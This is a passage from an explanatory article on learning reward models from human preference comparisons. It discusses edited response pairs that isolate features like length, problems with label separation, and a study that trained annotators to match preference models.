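In the simulations with a single neglected feature, explanations improved the learned reward at first but then made it worse. A person who considers only the distance to the laptop provides no evidence about how to trade that distance off against keeping the cup upright. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Separating two features completely can remove the comparison a developer needs to learn how they trade off.

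### Edited responses

For language models, a developer can create the missing pairs by editing a response, for example making it longer while keeping everything else the same as far as possible. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for deliberately intervening like this rather than collecting data passively. Bharadwaj and colleagues have come closest to testing the idea so far, using the rewritten examples described earlier to retrain reward models on jargon and vagueness.

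In the running example, an edit that adds one unit of length gives the difference vector (1, 0). If annotators chose the longer version 57% of the time, the weights would again be 0.27 and 1.12. But pairs that isolate length require about 3.4 times as many labels here as pairs that set length against accuracy to learn the division between the two weights equally well.

The labels also have to come from people, or from a deliberate decision about what they should be. Suppose a developer who wants the model to ignore length skips the annotators and always marks the longer version as worse. This again causes quasi-complete separation, this time with the length weight falling without limit. The model learns to penalise length by an amount that depends on when training stops. If the developer instead marks the longer version as better in half of the edited pairs and worse in the other half, the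 length weight is 0 and the accuracy weight is 1.386. This solution is unique, and it is right if length should not count.

Creating one response by editing the other breaks the independence between preferred and rejected responses that would guarantee that the Bradley–Terry model holds. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating this as a sign that the model may not hold, but dependent pairs can also follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If every response is compared only with its own edited version, and each of the two sometimes wins, some set of rewards always reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. The model can misfit only if it has to share features across pairs or if the same responses also appear in other comparisons.

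An edit usually changes more than one feature of a response. Suppose adding a unit of length also makes a response 0.2 units less accurate. The true log-odds for the longer version are then 0.27 − 0.2 × 1.12, or about 0.05. A model that measures length but not accuracy will give length almost no value. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn of the same error whenever a learned set of features omits something people care about. They add that nobody can list all the relevant features in advance, and that a network that has to learn them without labels may learn the wrong ones.

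### Changing how people choose

Even a unique reward can be wrong because people don't choose the way the formula assumes. The usual response is to improve the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead try to change how people express their preferences. They use multi-step tasks, where the partial-return and regret models can make different predictions.

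Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed some participants the quantities that a given preference model uses, trained others to follow the model, and for a third group changed only the wording of the question. The first two methods brought choices close to whichever of the two models was targeted. Rewording the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings. The first method requires knowing the true reward, so it can't be used in practice. When people had to apply their training to a new task, it failed to move their choices towards one of the two models, and the researchers suspect fatigue was the reason.

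For a chatbot that gives a single response, these preference models make the same predictions, so this training would change little. The general approach could still apply to length, since telling labelers to judge only accuracy might reduce their preference for long answers. But the developer would then be choosing part of the reward, and would need other evidence that the chatbot's users want the same thing.
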